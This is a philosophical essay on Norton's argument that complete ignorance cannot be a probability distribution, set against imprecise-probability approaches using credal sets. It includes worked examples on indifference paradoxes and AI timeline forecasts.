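# Can ignorance be a probability distribution? Norton's critique, imprecise probability and AI timeline forecasts

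## Probability and the principle of indifference

People often have to form beliefs about questions on which they have little or no evidence. They usually represent these beliefs with a probability distribution, which spreads a total of 1 over the possible answers. John Norton, a philosopher of science, argues that no probability distribution can represent complete ignorance, which means knowing how the possible outcomes relate logically but having no evidence about which is true. Isaac Levi, Peter Walley and James Joyce represent scant evidence with a set of distributions instead of one. Their disagreement matters for AI timeline forecasts, which give the probability that a defined level of AI will arrive by each date. Forecasters usually give one distribution, but they have some evidence, so a result about complete ignorance does not automatically apply to them.

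### Degrees of belief and additivity

A degree of belief, or credence, is how strongly someone believes a proposition, on a scale from 0 (certainly false) to 1 (certainly true). On the precise view, one probability distribution represents all of a rational person's degrees of belief, so these degrees obey the axioms of probability. Each lies between 0 and 1, and a logical truth gets exactly 1. They are also additive, which means that if A and B can't both be true, the probability of "A or B" is the sum of their probabilities. Someone who gives 0.3 to the grey horse winning a race and 0.2 to the black horse winning must give 0.5 to one of them winning.

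The full list of runners is a partition, a division of the possibilities into alternatives of which exactly one is true. By additivity, the probabilities over any partition sum to 1. When the possibilities form a continuum, such as all the moments at which something might happen, each single point usually has probability zero. A curve called a density then gives the probability of any interval as the area under the curve across that interval.

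### The betting argument

The best-known argument that people's degrees of belief should add up like this comes from Frank Ramsey and Bruno de Finetti, who tied degrees of belief to bets in the 1920s and 1930s. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Interpretations of Probability* gives a version in which a person's degree of belief in E is the price at which she would either buy or sell a bet that pays 1 if E is true and nothing otherwise. If her degree of belief is 0.3, she would buy or sell a one-dollar bet for 30 cents.

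If a person's betting prices break the probability axioms, a bookmaker can take her money whatever happens. In the simplest case, from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dutch Book Arguments*, someone has a degree of belief of 0.51 in a proposition and 0.51 in its negation. She pays $1.02 for two bets that together return exactly $1.

The argument for additivity takes one more step. Suppose her prices are 30 cents for the grey horse, 20 cents for the black horse, and only 40 cents for "grey or black". The bookmaker sells her the two single bets for 50 cents and buys the combined bet from her for 40, leaving her 10 cents down. If either horse wins, she collects a dollar on one bet and pays out a dollar on another. If neither wins, no more money changes hands. She loses 10 cents in every case, even though each bet looked fair to her on its own. If she had priced the combined bet at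 60 cents, the bookmaker would have reversed all the trades and made the same profit.

John Kemeny and R. Sherman Lehman each proved in 1955 that no finite set of bets at prices obeying the axioms guarantees a loss. If people who obey the axioms were also exposed to a guaranteed loss, the exposure of people who violate them would prove little.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy lists several weak points in the argument. A person can refuse to bet. A bookmaker could also reverse the same trades and give her a certain gain. And the price she sets may not reflect her degree of belief. Suppose she must post odds on a formula that is either a logical truth or a logical falsehood, and she cannot tell which. Any price between 0 and 1 exposes her to a certain loss, yet a middling degree of belief may fit her evidence best. For reasons like these, many defenders treat the sure loss as a symptom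 of a different fault, which is that she values the same prospect differently depending on how it is described.

The most important assumption here is that the bettor has a single price and will trade on either side of it. Bradley (2022), in *How to be an imprecise impermissivist*, states this as the rule that anyone who will not buy a bet at price x must be willing to sell it at every price above x. A cautious person might buy a bet at 20 cents or less, sell it at 60 cents or more, and decline to trade at any price in between. She breaks the rule, but no bookmaker can make her lose for certain on that bet. So the argument supports assigning one exact probability to each proposition only for people who must take one side of every bet.

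It also barely constrains which probabilities a person can assign. In Bradley's example, a coin of unknown bias will be tossed twice. Someone could give probability 0.01 to two heads, 0.01 to two tails, and 0.49 to each mixed order. Her degree of belief in heads on each toss is then 0.5, but after seeing one head, her degree of belief in a second is 0.01 divided by 0.5, or 2%. These beliefs satisfy every axiom, but almost nobody would call them reasonable.

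### The principle of indifference

The traditional way to choose the probabilities is older than the betting argument. Pierre-Simon Laplace defined probability as the number of favourable cases divided by the number of all "equally possible" cases, meaning cases about which we are equally undecided. In 1921 John Maynard Keynes named the underlying idea the principle of indifference. Norton (2008) states the principle in *Ignorance and Indifference*: if we have no grounds for preferring any of several outcomes, we should assign equal belief to each.

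Norton states the principle without mentioning probability. If we also assume that degrees of belief are probabilities, then n alternatives that we cannot tell apart each get probability 1/n. The physicist E. T. Jaynes derived the same result from a symmetry. If someone has no idea which of n outcomes is true, swapping the labels on two of them should not change her beliefs. This can hold for every pair only if all n probabilities are equal. For a quantity on a continuous scale, the corresponding rule is a flat density, which gives equal probability to intervals of equal length.

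The principle of indifference is uncontroversial in easy cases. If a prize is behind one of three doors and there is no clue which, each door gets a probability of 1/3. But equal probabilities can rest on either knowledge or ignorance. We know a good deal about a well-made die, and what we know bears equally on all six faces. With an unfamiliar question, we may know nothing that bears on any of the answers. The principle treats both alike, and its problems arise when we are ignorant.

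In an example from Keynes, a man comes from France, Ireland or Great Britain, and we have no evidence about which, not even the sizes of the countries. If we believe each equally, France gets a probability of 1/3. But we can also describe the same possibilities as France and the British Isles, where "British Isles" means Great Britain or Ireland. We have no evidence favouring either of these, so France gets 1/2, even though nothing about the man or our evidence has changed.

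The two answers contradict each other because probabilities are additive. If Ireland and Great Britain each have probability 1/3, the British Isles must have 2/3, and so cannot have the same probability as France. This conflict between equal probabilities over one partition and equal probabilities over another is called partition dependence. Norton finds the same structure in all the paradoxes of this family, in which someone merges two outcomes into one, or splits one into two, and applies the principle again.

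An obvious repair is to apply the principle only to the most finely divided outcomes. When two coins are tossed, one head can happen in two ways, so there are four cases with probability 1/4 each, rather than three ("no heads", "one head" and "two heads"). Norton points out in *Problems for Probability* that this count depends on knowing that somebody tossed the coins fairly and independently. If we know only that two coins are on display, a collector may have arranged them to show both faces, which would make "one head" nearly certain.

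The finest partition can also make learning impossible. If a coin of unknown bias is tossed eleven times and every sequence of heads and tails is equally probable, then after ten heads in a row the probability of an eleventh is still 1/2. Past tosses have no bearing on future ones, a result Bradley credits to the philosopher Rudolf Carnap. If the probability is instead spread equally over the possible numbers of heads, from zero to eleven, the probability of an eleventh head after ten is 11/12. This agrees with Laplace's rule of succession, under which the probability of another success after N in a row is (N + 1)/(N + 2). The choice of partition therefore determines how much a person can learn from evidence, as well as her initial probabilities.

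A continuous scale has no finest partition, because every interval splits into smaller ones. A flat density does not solve the problem, because the probabilities it gives depend on the choice of variable. Norton's example is a colour somewhere in the visible spectrum. Equal weight on wavelengths makes the band from 400 to 500 nanometres as probable as the band from 600 to 700. But the first band is about 150 terahertz wide and the second about 70, so equal weight on frequencies makes the first more than twice as probable. In a better-known example, a factory makes cubes with sides of up to one foot. The probability that the next cube has a side of half a foot or less is 1/2 with equal weight on length, 1/4 on face area, and 1/8 on volume.

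### A wait of between 1 and 40 years

The same thing happens with dates. Suppose, for illustration, that an AI milestone will take between 1 and 40 years to arrive, and that we know nothing else. How likely is it to arrive within 10 years?

If the waiting time is between 1 and 40 years, it seems natural to give each year equal weight, which makes the probability of arrival within 10 years 9/39, or 23%. Someone else might give equal weight to each speed of progress, where speed is the share of the remaining distance that researchers cover in a year. Speed is 1 divided by the waiting time, so it lies between 0.025 and 1, and arrival within 10 years requires a speed of at least 0.1. The probability is then 0.9/0.975, or 92%. A third person might regard the step from 2 years to 4 as the same size as the step from 10 to 20, and so put equal weight on the logarithm of the waiting time. This gives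 ln 10/ln 40, or 62%.

| Equal weight on | Probability within 10 years | Median waiting time |
|---|---|---|
| Years | 23% | 20.5 years |
| Speed of progress | 92% | just under 2 years |
| Logarithm of the waiting time | 62% | 6.3 years |

The end points matter as well. Raise the upper limit from 40 years to 100, and the three answers become 9%, 91% and 50%.

One argument for putting equal weight on the logarithm of the waiting time is that it treats waiting time and speed alike. If speed is defined as 40 divided by the waiting time, both quantities run from 1 to 40. A person who sees no difference between the two descriptions should then have the same distribution for both. Equal weight on the logarithm meets this condition, with a density of 1/(t ln 40) at a waiting time of t years, but equal weight on years or on speed does not.

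But so do many other distributions. The symmetry fixes the median at the square root of 40, about 6.3 years, but the probability of arrival within 10 years can still be anything from 50% to 100%. Norton reports that symmetry also fails to single out one distribution in a puzzle by the mathematician Richard von Mises about a mixture of wine and water, where the ratio of water to wine lies between 1/2 and 2. Treating the two liquids alike rules out a flat density. The most familiar density that meets this requirement is 1/(x ln 4) at ratio x, but there are arbitrarily many others.

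Real forecasts have the same form as these toy answers. An AI timeline forecast is normally a single curve that gives the probability that the milestone will have arrived by each date. Epoch AI's *grokking semi informative priors* shows one such curve, from an older forecast by a researcher named Davidson. Forecasters often report only the curve's median, as in the AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), or a few percentiles, such as the dates by which they think arrival is 10% and 90% likely. Even Forethought's *Broad Timelines*, which advises favouring neither short nor long timelines while experts still disagree, recommends holding one broad distribution.

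### Ways out

Bradley states the general result that no degrees of belief can both obey the probability axioms and stay the same under every transformation of the possibilities. People have responded by restricting the principle of indifference, by giving up the axioms, or by giving up the idea that a person has only one distribution.

Those who restrict the principle look for the right partition, or for a rule about when two descriptions are on a par. Keynes tried to bar the principle from alternatives that split into further alternatives of the same kind. In *The Principles of Probability*, Swanson (2024) builds a formal logic where the principle has exact conditions of use, and considers this version as free of paradox as any proven theorem. That may well be right about the logic, but someone still has to write each problem in the formal language before the theorem applies. In the 40-year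 example, the disagreement over whether to use years or speed could easily recur at that step.

Norton keeps the principle of indifference and rejects probability as a representation of complete ignorance. If someone who knows nothing should have equal belief in France, in Ireland and in the British Isles, then their beliefs should not be additive.

Levi, Walley and Joyce keep additivity within each distribution but let a person hold many distributions at once. Someone in the 40-year example doesn't have to choose among 23%, 62% and 92%, because her beliefs can include a different distribution for each answer.

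## Norton's case that complete ignorance is not a probability distribution

Most writers blame the principle of indifference when equal probabilities over one partition contradict equal probabilities over another, as they did for the man from France, Ireland or Great Britain. Norton considers the principle close to a platitude and blames additivity instead.

So far, a defender of probability could still keep additivity and drop indifference. Norton therefore adds a second principle, about descriptions rather than outcomes, and argues that it leads to the same conclusion.

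### The invariance of ignorance

Under Norton's second principle, the invariance of ignorance, a state of ignorance should stay the same when we move between two perfectly symmetric descriptions of the possibilities. Two descriptions are perfectly symmetric if they cover the same possibilities, differ only in their labels, and are related by a self-inverting relabelling, which means that doing it twice brings back the original. Swapping two names is self-inverting, and so is replacing a number x by 1/x.

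These conditions are stricter than the ones Jaynes used. *Prior Probabilities* (Jaynes 1968) starts from the requirement that people with the same prior information should assign the same probabilities. Jaynes later applied this to two people who measure the same unknown time in different units, and concluded that both should use the same density. Only a density proportional to 1/t meets this condition for every choice of units. Norton objects that the two people are not in the same position. If one uses minutes and the other seconds, both know that the reading in minutes will be a sixtieth of the reading in seconds. A self-inverting swap leaves no such difference, because the two descriptions share every feature.

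### Wine and water

In the earlier example of a glass of wine and water, the ratio of water to wine, x, lies between 1/2 and 2, so the ratio of wine to water, 1/x, does too. How likely is it that x is at most 1, meaning that the glass holds no more water than wine?

If every value of x gets equal weight, the answer is 1/3, because the interval from 1/2 to 1 is a third of the range. If every value of 1/x gets equal weight instead, the answer is 2/3, because the same glasses have values from 1 to 2, which is two thirds of the range.

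We cannot defend either description as the natural one here, because swapping the words "water" and "wine" turns the first into the second. Any reason for spreading probability evenly over one ratio is therefore equally a reason for spreading it evenly over the other. In many other puzzles of this kind, someone can argue that one description is more natural. A cube factory might set its machines by length, for example, which would be a reason to ignore volume.

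To see why this symmetry rules out a flat density, let p(x) be the density for x. The same glasses must have the same probability under either description, so the density for the other ratio, at the value 1/x, must be x²p(x). Since the descriptions are symmetric, the two densities must also be the same function. This gives the condition

p(1/x) = x²p(x).

A flat density doesn't satisfy the equation, because the left side stays constant while the right side grows with x. The density 1/(x ln 4) does, since both sides equal x/ln 4. Under this density, the probability that x is at most 1 is ln 2/ln 4, or 1/2.

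Every other density that passes also gives 1/2, because the swap exchanges the glasses below 1 with those above it. As in the 40-year example, the symmetry determines little else. To build a density that passes, Norton can pick any shape between 1 and 2, use the condition to fill in the part from 1/2 to 1, and scale the total to 1.

### Two symmetries that leave no density

The symmetry left too many distributions to choose from, but it did not rule them all out, so one could still defend the precise view fairly comfortably. Norton's next example rules out every distribution.

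Suppose we know only that a quantity x lies strictly between 0 and 1. We can redescribe it as 1 − x, or as 1 − √(2x − x²), whose graph is a quarter circle. Both new quantities also lie between 0 and 1, and applying either redescription twice returns x. By the invariance principle, x and both new quantities should have the same probability density.

The first redescription turns values of x below 0.2 into values above 0.8, so "below 0.2" and "above 0.8" must be equally probable. The second turns them into values above 0.4, so "below 0.2" and "above 0.4" must be equally probable too. "Above 0.4" and "above 0.8" therefore have the same probability, so the interval between 0.4 and 0.8 has probability zero. If we start from 0.4 instead of 0.2, the same reasoning gives zero probability to the interval from 0.2 to 0.6. Every point between 0 and 1 falls inside some interval of this kind, so the density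 is zero everywhere and cannot add up to 1.

Norton quotes a 1973 paper in which Jaynes anticipated this difficulty and suggested that the wine-water problem may have too many symmetries for any distribution to satisfy. In his 2003 textbook, Jaynes instead answers that "complete initial ignorance" is too vague to define a mathematical problem until we specify which redescriptions leave the problem unchanged. Norton calls this circular, because Jaynes's main reason for calling the problem vague is that his own method cannot solve it.

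I think Norton's argument is stronger than Jaynes's, even by Jaynes's own standard. In 1968 Jaynes called a piece of information testable if, for any proposed distribution, we can determine whether the distribution agrees with it. Complete ignorance is testable in this sense, because we can check any distribution against the two redescriptions, and every distribution fails.

But part of Jaynes's reply still holds. If x is the share of voters who support a candidate, then 1 − x is the share who do not, while 1 − √(2x − x²) is not the share of anything. Someone who knows what x measures has a reason to take the first redescription more seriously than the second. Norton's example applies only to a person without such knowledge, and few people who ask a real question lack it.

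### One value for every proposition

Without additivity, the two principles can require two outcomes combined to have the same degree of belief as either one alone. Suppose exactly one of three outcomes, A, B and C, is true. By indifference, each gets the same degree of belief, which Norton calls I. If we merge B and C into the single outcome "B or C", we are still ignorant, so A and "B or C" should get equal belief. A already has the value I, so "B or C" must have it too.

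We can repeat this with any merger or split, so every contingent proposition (one that logic alone neither proves nor refutes) gets the same value I. Logical truths keep the value 1 and contradictions keep 0.

The ignorance value I, which every contingent proposition receives, cannot be a probability. Suppose it were some number p, and that exactly one of A, B and C is true. "B or C" would have probability p because it is contingent, but also 2p because the probabilities of B and C add. So p = 2p, which makes p zero, yet the probabilities of A, B and C must sum to 1. The contradiction requires at least three outcomes, because two outcomes can each have probability 1/2.

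Someone could block the argument by allowing indifference only over the finest partition. Norton answers this in a later chapter, *Why Not Bayes*, with the wine and water again. If we cut the range of x into three equal parts, we split the glasses with more water into two groups and leave those with more wine as one. If we cut the range of 1/x into three equal parts, we do the opposite, so neither partition is finer than the other.

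Norton also reaches I through a separate argument about negation. In an example from *Induction without Probabilities* (Norton 2007), someone with no idea of the facts is told that a Latin sentence by Julius Caesar means that Gaul is not divided into three parts. She then learns that the translation was wrong and the sentence means that Gaul *is* divided into three parts. Her belief in the sentence should not change. Under complete ignorance, a proposition and its negation must therefore have the same value.

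Norton's fuller version of the argument is a parable about code books. We are waiting for a coded message about two things that can both be true, "land" and "sea". These can be combined into sixteen messages, each with a number. In Book A, code 6 means "sea". In Book B, each number means the negation of what it means in Book A, so code 6 means "not sea". If we learn at the last minute that Book B is in use, our ignorance about code 6 doesn't change, so "sea" and "not sea" must have equal value.

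This gives us pairs of equal values, but different pairs could still have different values. To link them, Norton assumes that a proposition never deserves more belief than something it entails. "Sea but not land" entails "sea", so its value is no higher than that of "sea", which equals the value of "not sea". "Not sea" in turn entails "land or not sea", so its value is no higher than that of "land or not sea". But "land or not sea" is the negation of "sea but not land", so those two values are equal. Since the values never fall along this sequence and end where they began, all four are equal. The same reasoning covers all fourteen contingent messages.

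One could object to treating "land and sea" like its negation, since the first is true in one of the four possible combinations and the second in three. Norton replies that such counts depend on how we partition the possibilities. "No more water than wine" is one part out of three when we divide up x, and two out of three when we divide up 1/x. This reply works for someone who cannot tell which partition is right, but someone who knows that there are exactly four combinations might still think "not both" is the safer guess.

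The philosopher Roger White, who defends the principle of indifference, makes a related point in *Evidential Symmetry and Mushy Credence*. He argues that the principle cannot be to blame for the contradiction, because the contradiction appears before anyone mentions probability. His example is a square of unknown size, but the argument also works for wine and water. Suppose our evidence supports "x is between 1/2 and 1" just as well as "x is between 1 and 1.5", and also just as well as "x is between 1 and 2". Then it supports the last two claims equally, even though the range from 1 to 2 is wider and includes the range from 1 to 1.5. White finds this absurd and concludes that we were wrong to think our evidence was equal across both partitions.

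Norton accepts the conclusion that White finds absurd. On his view, a broader claim never deserves less belief than a narrower one, but it need not deserve more. White can point out that a bet on "between 1 and 2" wins whenever a bet on "between 1 and 1.5" does, and might also win when the narrower bet loses. Even a completely ignorant person should prefer the broader bet at the same price, but the value I does not reflect that preference. I think this is a real weakness in Norton's view.

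White's position is also incomplete until he says which of the equalities fails. By symmetry, if the three parts of the range of x are not equally supported, neither are the three parts of the range of 1/x. The density 1/(x ln 4), for example, gives 29% to the interval from 1 to 1.5 and 21% to the interval from 1.5 to 2, but nothing we were told about the glass favours the first. White can reply that evidence may favour one side without our noticing. That would keep the principle consistent, but an ignorant person still wouldn't know what probability to assign.

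One could also deny that the two claims can be compared. According to Norton, Eva's *Principles of Indifference* (2019) takes this kind of approach, allowing some degrees of support to be neither equal nor ranked.

### No support and evidence against

In *Cosmic Confusions*, Norton (2010) adds an objection that does not depend on these puzzles. A low probability can mean either that the evidence counts against a proposition or only that there are many alternatives and no evidence about any of them. By then he regretted his earlier use of "ignorance" and preferred "degrees of support", meaning how strongly evidence bears on a proposition regardless of what anyone believes.

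Norton's example involves other universes where Planck's constant, which sets the scale of quantum effects, has a different value. In one theory, a random process creates universes and spreads the values widely, with known probabilities. The constant is then unlikely to fall in any particular small interval, and we have good evidence that it falls outside. In another theory, the constant varies but we have no indication of how. If we again give the small interval a low probability, we must give a high probability to everything outside it, and so treat a claim as strongly supported when we have no evidence about it.

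The trouble comes from additivity, which requires the probabilities of a proposition and its negation to sum to 1. Lowering one raises the other. As Norton puts it in *Challenges to Bayesian Confirmation Theory*, the scale therefore runs from belief to disbelief and has no separate place for ignorance.

One Bayesian answer is that evidence is neutral when it leaves a probability unchanged. Norton replies that this measures what a new piece of evidence adds, while he is asking about the total support for a proposition.

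Benétreau-Dupin (2014), in *The Bayesian Who Knew Too Much*, agrees with the complaint and offers a more everyday example. If there are 20,000 plausible word counts for *The Tempest*, a flat distribution gives each a probability of 1/20,000. We would also give a tiny probability to Shakespeare having written the screenplay of the 1956 film *Forbidden Planet*. Yet learning that the play has exactly 16,633 words should not astonish us the way learning that Shakespeare wrote the screenplay should.

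The example shows that two low probabilities can rest on very different evidence, but it is less convincing as a case against low probabilities. Most of us would reasonably bet at long odds that the play does *not* have exactly 16,633 words, because we know roughly how long plays are and that many nearby counts are just as plausible. This knowledge is partial evidence, whereas Norton's argument is about having no evidence.

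His better examples are arguments that draw a strong conclusion from almost nothing. The philosopher Peter van Inwagen asked why there is anything at all, and reasoned that only one possible world is empty while infinitely many are not. If all are equally probable, the probability of there being nothing is zero. Van Inwagen suspected something was wrong with this argument. Norton argues that adding up many unsupported possibilities does not produce a supported one. If each world has the value I, then the claim "one of the non-empty worlds is actual" also has the value I.

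The doomsday argument, which concerns when the world will end, is another case. Suppose the world will last T years and is now t years old. If we are equally likely to find ourselves at any point in its life, the density for finding it at age t is 1/T. Updating on its age makes an end at year 1,000 ten times more probable than before, relative to an end at year 10,000, so we should expect the end sooner. Norton points out that the factor of 10 comes entirely from additivity, because a flat density over T years must equal 1/T to sum to 1. If we instead start from I and learn only that the world has lasted t years, all later end dates keep equal support. A defender could say that 1/T expresses the assumption that we are a random sample from history, rather than ignorance. Norton answers that no known facts support that assumption.

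### Learning and betting

The most serious problem for the ignorance state I, which Norton admits in his 2008 paper, is that it resists Bayesian updating. A person who starts from a probability distribution has a rule for turning new evidence into new degrees of belief, but it is unclear what a person who starts from I should do with new evidence.

Norton offered a partial rule in 2010. If two theories both have the value I, and both entail the new evidence, they stay equal afterwards. To motivate it, he imagines a quantity with infinitely many possible values, k₁, k₂, k₃ and so on. Someone with no evidence arbitrarily gives k₁₃₅ a probability of 0.00095 and k₁₃₆ a probability of 0.00005. She then learns that the true value is one of these two. By Bayes's theorem she must now be 95% confident in k₁₃₅, only because of her arbitrary first choice. Under Norton's rule, k₁₃₅ and k₁₃₆ stay equal.

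The rule prevents a mistake, but it only covers ties. It does not explain how one theory becomes better supported than another when the evidence fits it better without following from it, and most learning is of that kind. Benétreau-Dupin objects that after enough draws from an urn that may be biased, we should be able to form a view about the bias, but it is unclear how Norton's ignorance value, I, could develop into one. Norton concedes that he has no complete logic that covers both neutral and unfavourable evidence.

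Betting raises a similar difficulty. If A, B and C each have the same value as their negations, then even odds would seem fair on each. But someone who bets a dollar at even odds on all three wins one bet and loses two, so she loses a dollar whatever happens. In *Why Not Bayes*, Norton argues that the mistake is accepting the bets, which a person in this state should refuse. He also grants that people in casinos, insurance and futures markets have practical reasons to use probabilities. His reply therefore helps people who can refuse to bet, but it offers much less to someone who has to act under complete ignorance.

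### Where Norton thinks the state applies

Norton accepts probability for some subjects. According to his material theory of induction, the facts of a subject determine how we should reason about it. For example, physical law gives a radioactive atom a definite chance of decaying within an hour, so our degree of belief that it will decay should match that chance. Norton thinks we should not invent chances where the facts supply none.

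Norton's example in *Induction without Probabilities* is a small mass at rest on top of a frictionless dome. The dome is shaped so that the outward force on a unit mass at distance r from the top is √r. The force is zero at the top, so the mass can stay there forever. But Newton's laws also allow it to start moving at any time T, in any direction, with nothing to set it off. Its distance from the top at a later time t is then (t − T)⁴/144. The laws don't assign probabilities to the possible starting times.

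The formula for radioactive decay would give a probability for when the mass moves, but only if we choose a time constant. The formula is a natural candidate because an atom's chance of decaying in the next second does not depend on how long it has already lasted, and the dome's physics likewise does not depend on how long the mass has been at rest. With a time constant of 0.1 seconds, the mass is almost certain to move within the first second, while with a constant of 10 seconds, the probability is under 10%. Nothing about the dome favours either number, so choosing one adds physics that the dome does not have. Norton concludes that "it moves in the first ten seconds" and "it moves in the first hundred" both get the value "possible", which plays the same role as I.

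The dome is an idealised system in which we know all the relevant facts, and Norton admits that it is a little contrived. In ordinary problems we are often unsure what the relevant facts are, and therefore which way of reasoning they support. Norton expects the same principle to hold in these problems, but he has not shown that they call for I. In *Why Not Bayes* he also allows for cases in between, where the facts are too weak to support a single distribution but strong enough to support a set of distributions, or upper and lower bounds on the probabilities.

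## Levi, Walley and Joyce: ignorance as a set of distributions

Norton allows a set of distributions where the facts are too weak to support a single one. Levi, Walley and Joyce go further by treating a set as the normal way to represent scant evidence and a single distribution as the special case where the evidence is good. A person's credal set is the set of distributions that together represent her beliefs.

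### Why use a set

Levi thinks that evidence can be too thin to justify any particular probability. In a passage quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Historical appendix*, he writes that a definite probability may be "unwarranted and arbitrary" on the available evidence. He is describing someone who has looked at the evidence clearly and judged that no exact number follows from it, not someone who has an exact degree of belief but cannot say what it is.

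Levi also requires a credal set to be convex, meaning it contains every weighted average of its members. He thinks someone torn between probabilities of 0.2 and 0.6 shouldn't rule out any value in between in advance, because each is a possible way to settle the conflict. An awkward side effect is that averaging can make two events dependent even when both of the original distributions treat them as independent. Suppose two distributions treat a pair of coins as independent, but one gives each coin a 90% chance of heads and the other gives each a 10% chance. Their equal average gives each coin a 0.5 probability of heads, but it gives two heads a probability of 0.41, not the 0.25 that independence would require.

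Walley starts from betting. The two-sided argument for additivity assumed that a person would buy and sell a bet at the same price. C. A. B. Smith and Peter Williams dropped this assumption in the 1960s and 1970s, and Walley's 1991 book *Statistical Reasoning with Imprecise Probabilities* developed the idea into a full theory. Wheeler's *A Gentle Approach to Imprecise Probability* gives the example of a person who will buy a bet that pays one euro for up to 30 cents and sell it for 70 cents or more.

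These prices don't expose her to a sure loss. If she buys a bet on the proposition and a bet against it for 30 cents each, she pays 60 cents and gets a euro back. She can face a sure loss only if someone forces her to take the other side of every bet she turns down. She might then have to sell both bets for 31 cents each, collecting 62 cents and paying out a euro.

Walley's standard of coherence is weaker than de Finetti's because it allows a person to have separate prices for buying and selling a bet. She must still avoid sure losses and accept any combination of bets that gains whatever happens. Bradley reports that people meet this standard exactly when their highest buying prices are the lowest probabilities in some credal set. A credal set can therefore represent both Walley's cautious bettor and Levi's undecided judge.

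Joyce's reason is close to Levi's. Joyce calls imprecise degrees of belief "the proper response to unspecific evidence" (quoted in Elga's *Subjective Probabilities Should Be Sharp*). Vallinder's *Imprecise Bayesianism and Global Belief Inertia* illustrates the idea with three urns of 100 marbles. One holds 50 black and 50 white marbles, another holds black and white marbles in an unknown ratio, and the last holds marbles of unknown colours. The probability of drawing black from the 50-50 urn is 0.5. For the urn with unknown colours, the principle of indifference gives 1/2 if we distinguish black from not black, and 1/11 if we use the eleven basic colour words of English. Joyce would use an exact probability only for the 50-50 urn, and would use the set of all distributions compatible with the evidence for the other two.

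Joyce compares a person's credal set to a committee. Each member has one probability distribution and updates it by Bayes's rule when evidence arrives. The person's opinions are those that all the members share. If every member gives A a higher probability than B, she is more confident in A. If the members disagree, it is indeterminate which she considers more likely.

### Lower and upper probabilities

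The lower probability of a proposition A is the smallest probability that any member of the credal set gives it, and the upper probability is the largest. Because each member's probabilities for A and not-A sum to 1, the upper probability of A is 1 minus the lower probability of not-A. In Walley's betting terms, the lower probability is the highest price a person would pay for a bet on A, and the upper probability is the lowest price at which she would sell it.

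These bounds need not be additive. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Imprecise Probabilities* (2014) gives the example of an urn with 90 marbles, of which 30 are red and the rest are blue or yellow in an unknown proportion. Blue and yellow each have a lower probability of 0 and an upper probability of 2/3, but "blue or yellow" has a probability of exactly 2/3 under every distribution in the set. The whole set is a better record of someone's beliefs than a list of bounds, because the bounds don't show that more blue marbles would mean fewer yellow ones.

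The same urn, from Daniel Ellsberg's 1961 work, provides a practical reason for using sets. Many people would rather bet on red than on blue, and would also rather bet on "not red" than on "not blue". No single distribution supports both preferences, because the first requires red to be more probable than blue and the second requires the reverse. A person with a credal set can explain both choices as a preference for bets with known odds.

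### The vacuous set

The natural choice for representing complete ignorance is the vacuous set, which contains every probability distribution over the possibilities. A contingent proposition is true in some possible cases and false in others. Its probability is 1 if a distribution puts all its weight on a case where it is true, and 0 if all the weight is on a case where it is false. Mixtures of these two distributions give every value in between, so every contingent proposition has the range 0 to 1.

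In Keynes's example, France, Ireland and the British Isles each get this range. No contradiction follows, because the distribution that gives France 1/3 and the one that gives it 1/2 are different members of the set.

The range from 0 to 1 represents ignorance much as Norton's value I does, but the set of distributions behind it contains more information. In the wine and water example, every distribution in the set makes "x is between 1 and 2" at least as probable as "x is between 1 and 1.5", and many make it more probable. A completely ignorant person therefore has a reason to bet on the wider interval when both bets have the same price. Assigning the value I to both claims could not give her that reason.

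Sets of distributions also distinguish two situations that a single distribution cannot, as de Cooman and Miranda argue in *Symmetry of Models versus Models of Symmetry* (2007). If you know nothing about a coin, which may even have two heads, your beliefs shouldn't change when someone swaps the labels "heads" and "tails". They shouldn't change if you know that the coin is fair, either. A single distribution must therefore give heads a probability of 1/2 in both cases. But suppose you must choose between a bet that wins a euro on heads and loses one on tails, and the reverse bet. If you know the coin is fair, you are indifferent, so an extra cent on one bet would make you prefer it. If you know nothing about the coin, you are undecided and may well remain so even with the extra cent.

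A credal set is weakly invariant under a relabelling if the relabelling turns each member into a member of the same set, leaving the set as a whole unchanged. It is strongly invariant if each member stays the same. Suppose a set has two members, which give heads probabilities of 0.3 and 0.7. Swapping heads and tails exchanges them, so the set is weakly but not strongly invariant. Weak invariance fits the unknown coin, where we merely lack a reason to treat the sides differently, while strong invariance fits the fair coin, where we know the sides are alike.

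Norton's two redescriptions of a number between 0 and 1 ruled out every density as a representation of ignorance, but they leave the vacuous set unchanged. This is because the vacuous set contains all probability distributions, and each redescription turns one distribution into another.

De Cooman and Miranda proved a more general theorem, which Bradley reports, that the vacuous set is the only coherent credal set that is weakly invariant under all transformations of the possibilities, including those that send several possibilities to one. If the set only had to be invariant under swaps, a probability of 1/3 for each of Keynes's three countries would also qualify.

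Those countries show why the theorem holds. One transformation sends all three to France, which turns any distribution into one that assigns probability 1 to France. A weakly invariant set must therefore contain that distribution, and likewise the corresponding distributions for Ireland and Great Britain. If the set is convex, it also contains every weighted average of these, which means every distribution over the three countries. No set can be strongly invariant under all transformations, because each member would have to assign probability 1 to both France and Ireland.

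### Can narrower ranges escape partition dependence?

The vacuous set is extreme, so it would be convenient if equal but narrower ranges, such as 0.2 to 0.8 for each alternative, also solved the problem. Joyce and Brian Weatherson have argued that sets of distributions can solve it. *The Principle of Indifference and Imprecise Probability* (Rinard, 2014) examines this proposal using the cube factory, which here makes boxes with sides of up to 2 metres. We can divide the boxes by side length into those of at most 1 metre and those above, or by face area into four bands, each 1 square metre wide. The lowest area band contains exactly the boxes with sides of at most 1 metre.

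Suppose every alternative in both partitions gets the same range, with lower probability a. Side length has only two alternatives, so the upper probability must be 1 − a. Some distribution in the set then gives the smallest boxes a probability equal to 1 − a, or as close to it as we like, which leaves about a for the other three area bands together. Each of those bands must get at least a, so 3a can't be more than a, and a must be zero. Equal ranges therefore fit both partitions only if they run from 0 to 1.

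Rinard, in *Against Radical Credal Imprecision*, argues that this range conflicts with plausible judgements about comparative confidence. Suppose we have no evidence about some proposition P, and we hold one ticket in a fair lottery with a million tickets. Most people would be more confident that the ticket will lose than that P is true. But the range for P includes probabilities above 0.999999, the chance that the ticket will lose, so losing isn't more probable than P on every member of the credal set. Someone who believes that ignorance rules out such comparisons could accept this result, but giving up such a plausible judgement is a serious drawback.

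### Norton's objection

Norton thinks that credal sets only imitate ignorance. In a passage quoted by Benétreau-Dupin, he calls them "a convenient fiction", because an ignorant person holds none of the possible beliefs, while the set seems to represent someone who holds all of them at once. He also objects that a set describes uncertainty about which probabilities are right, whereas ignorance is just not knowing which outcome is true.

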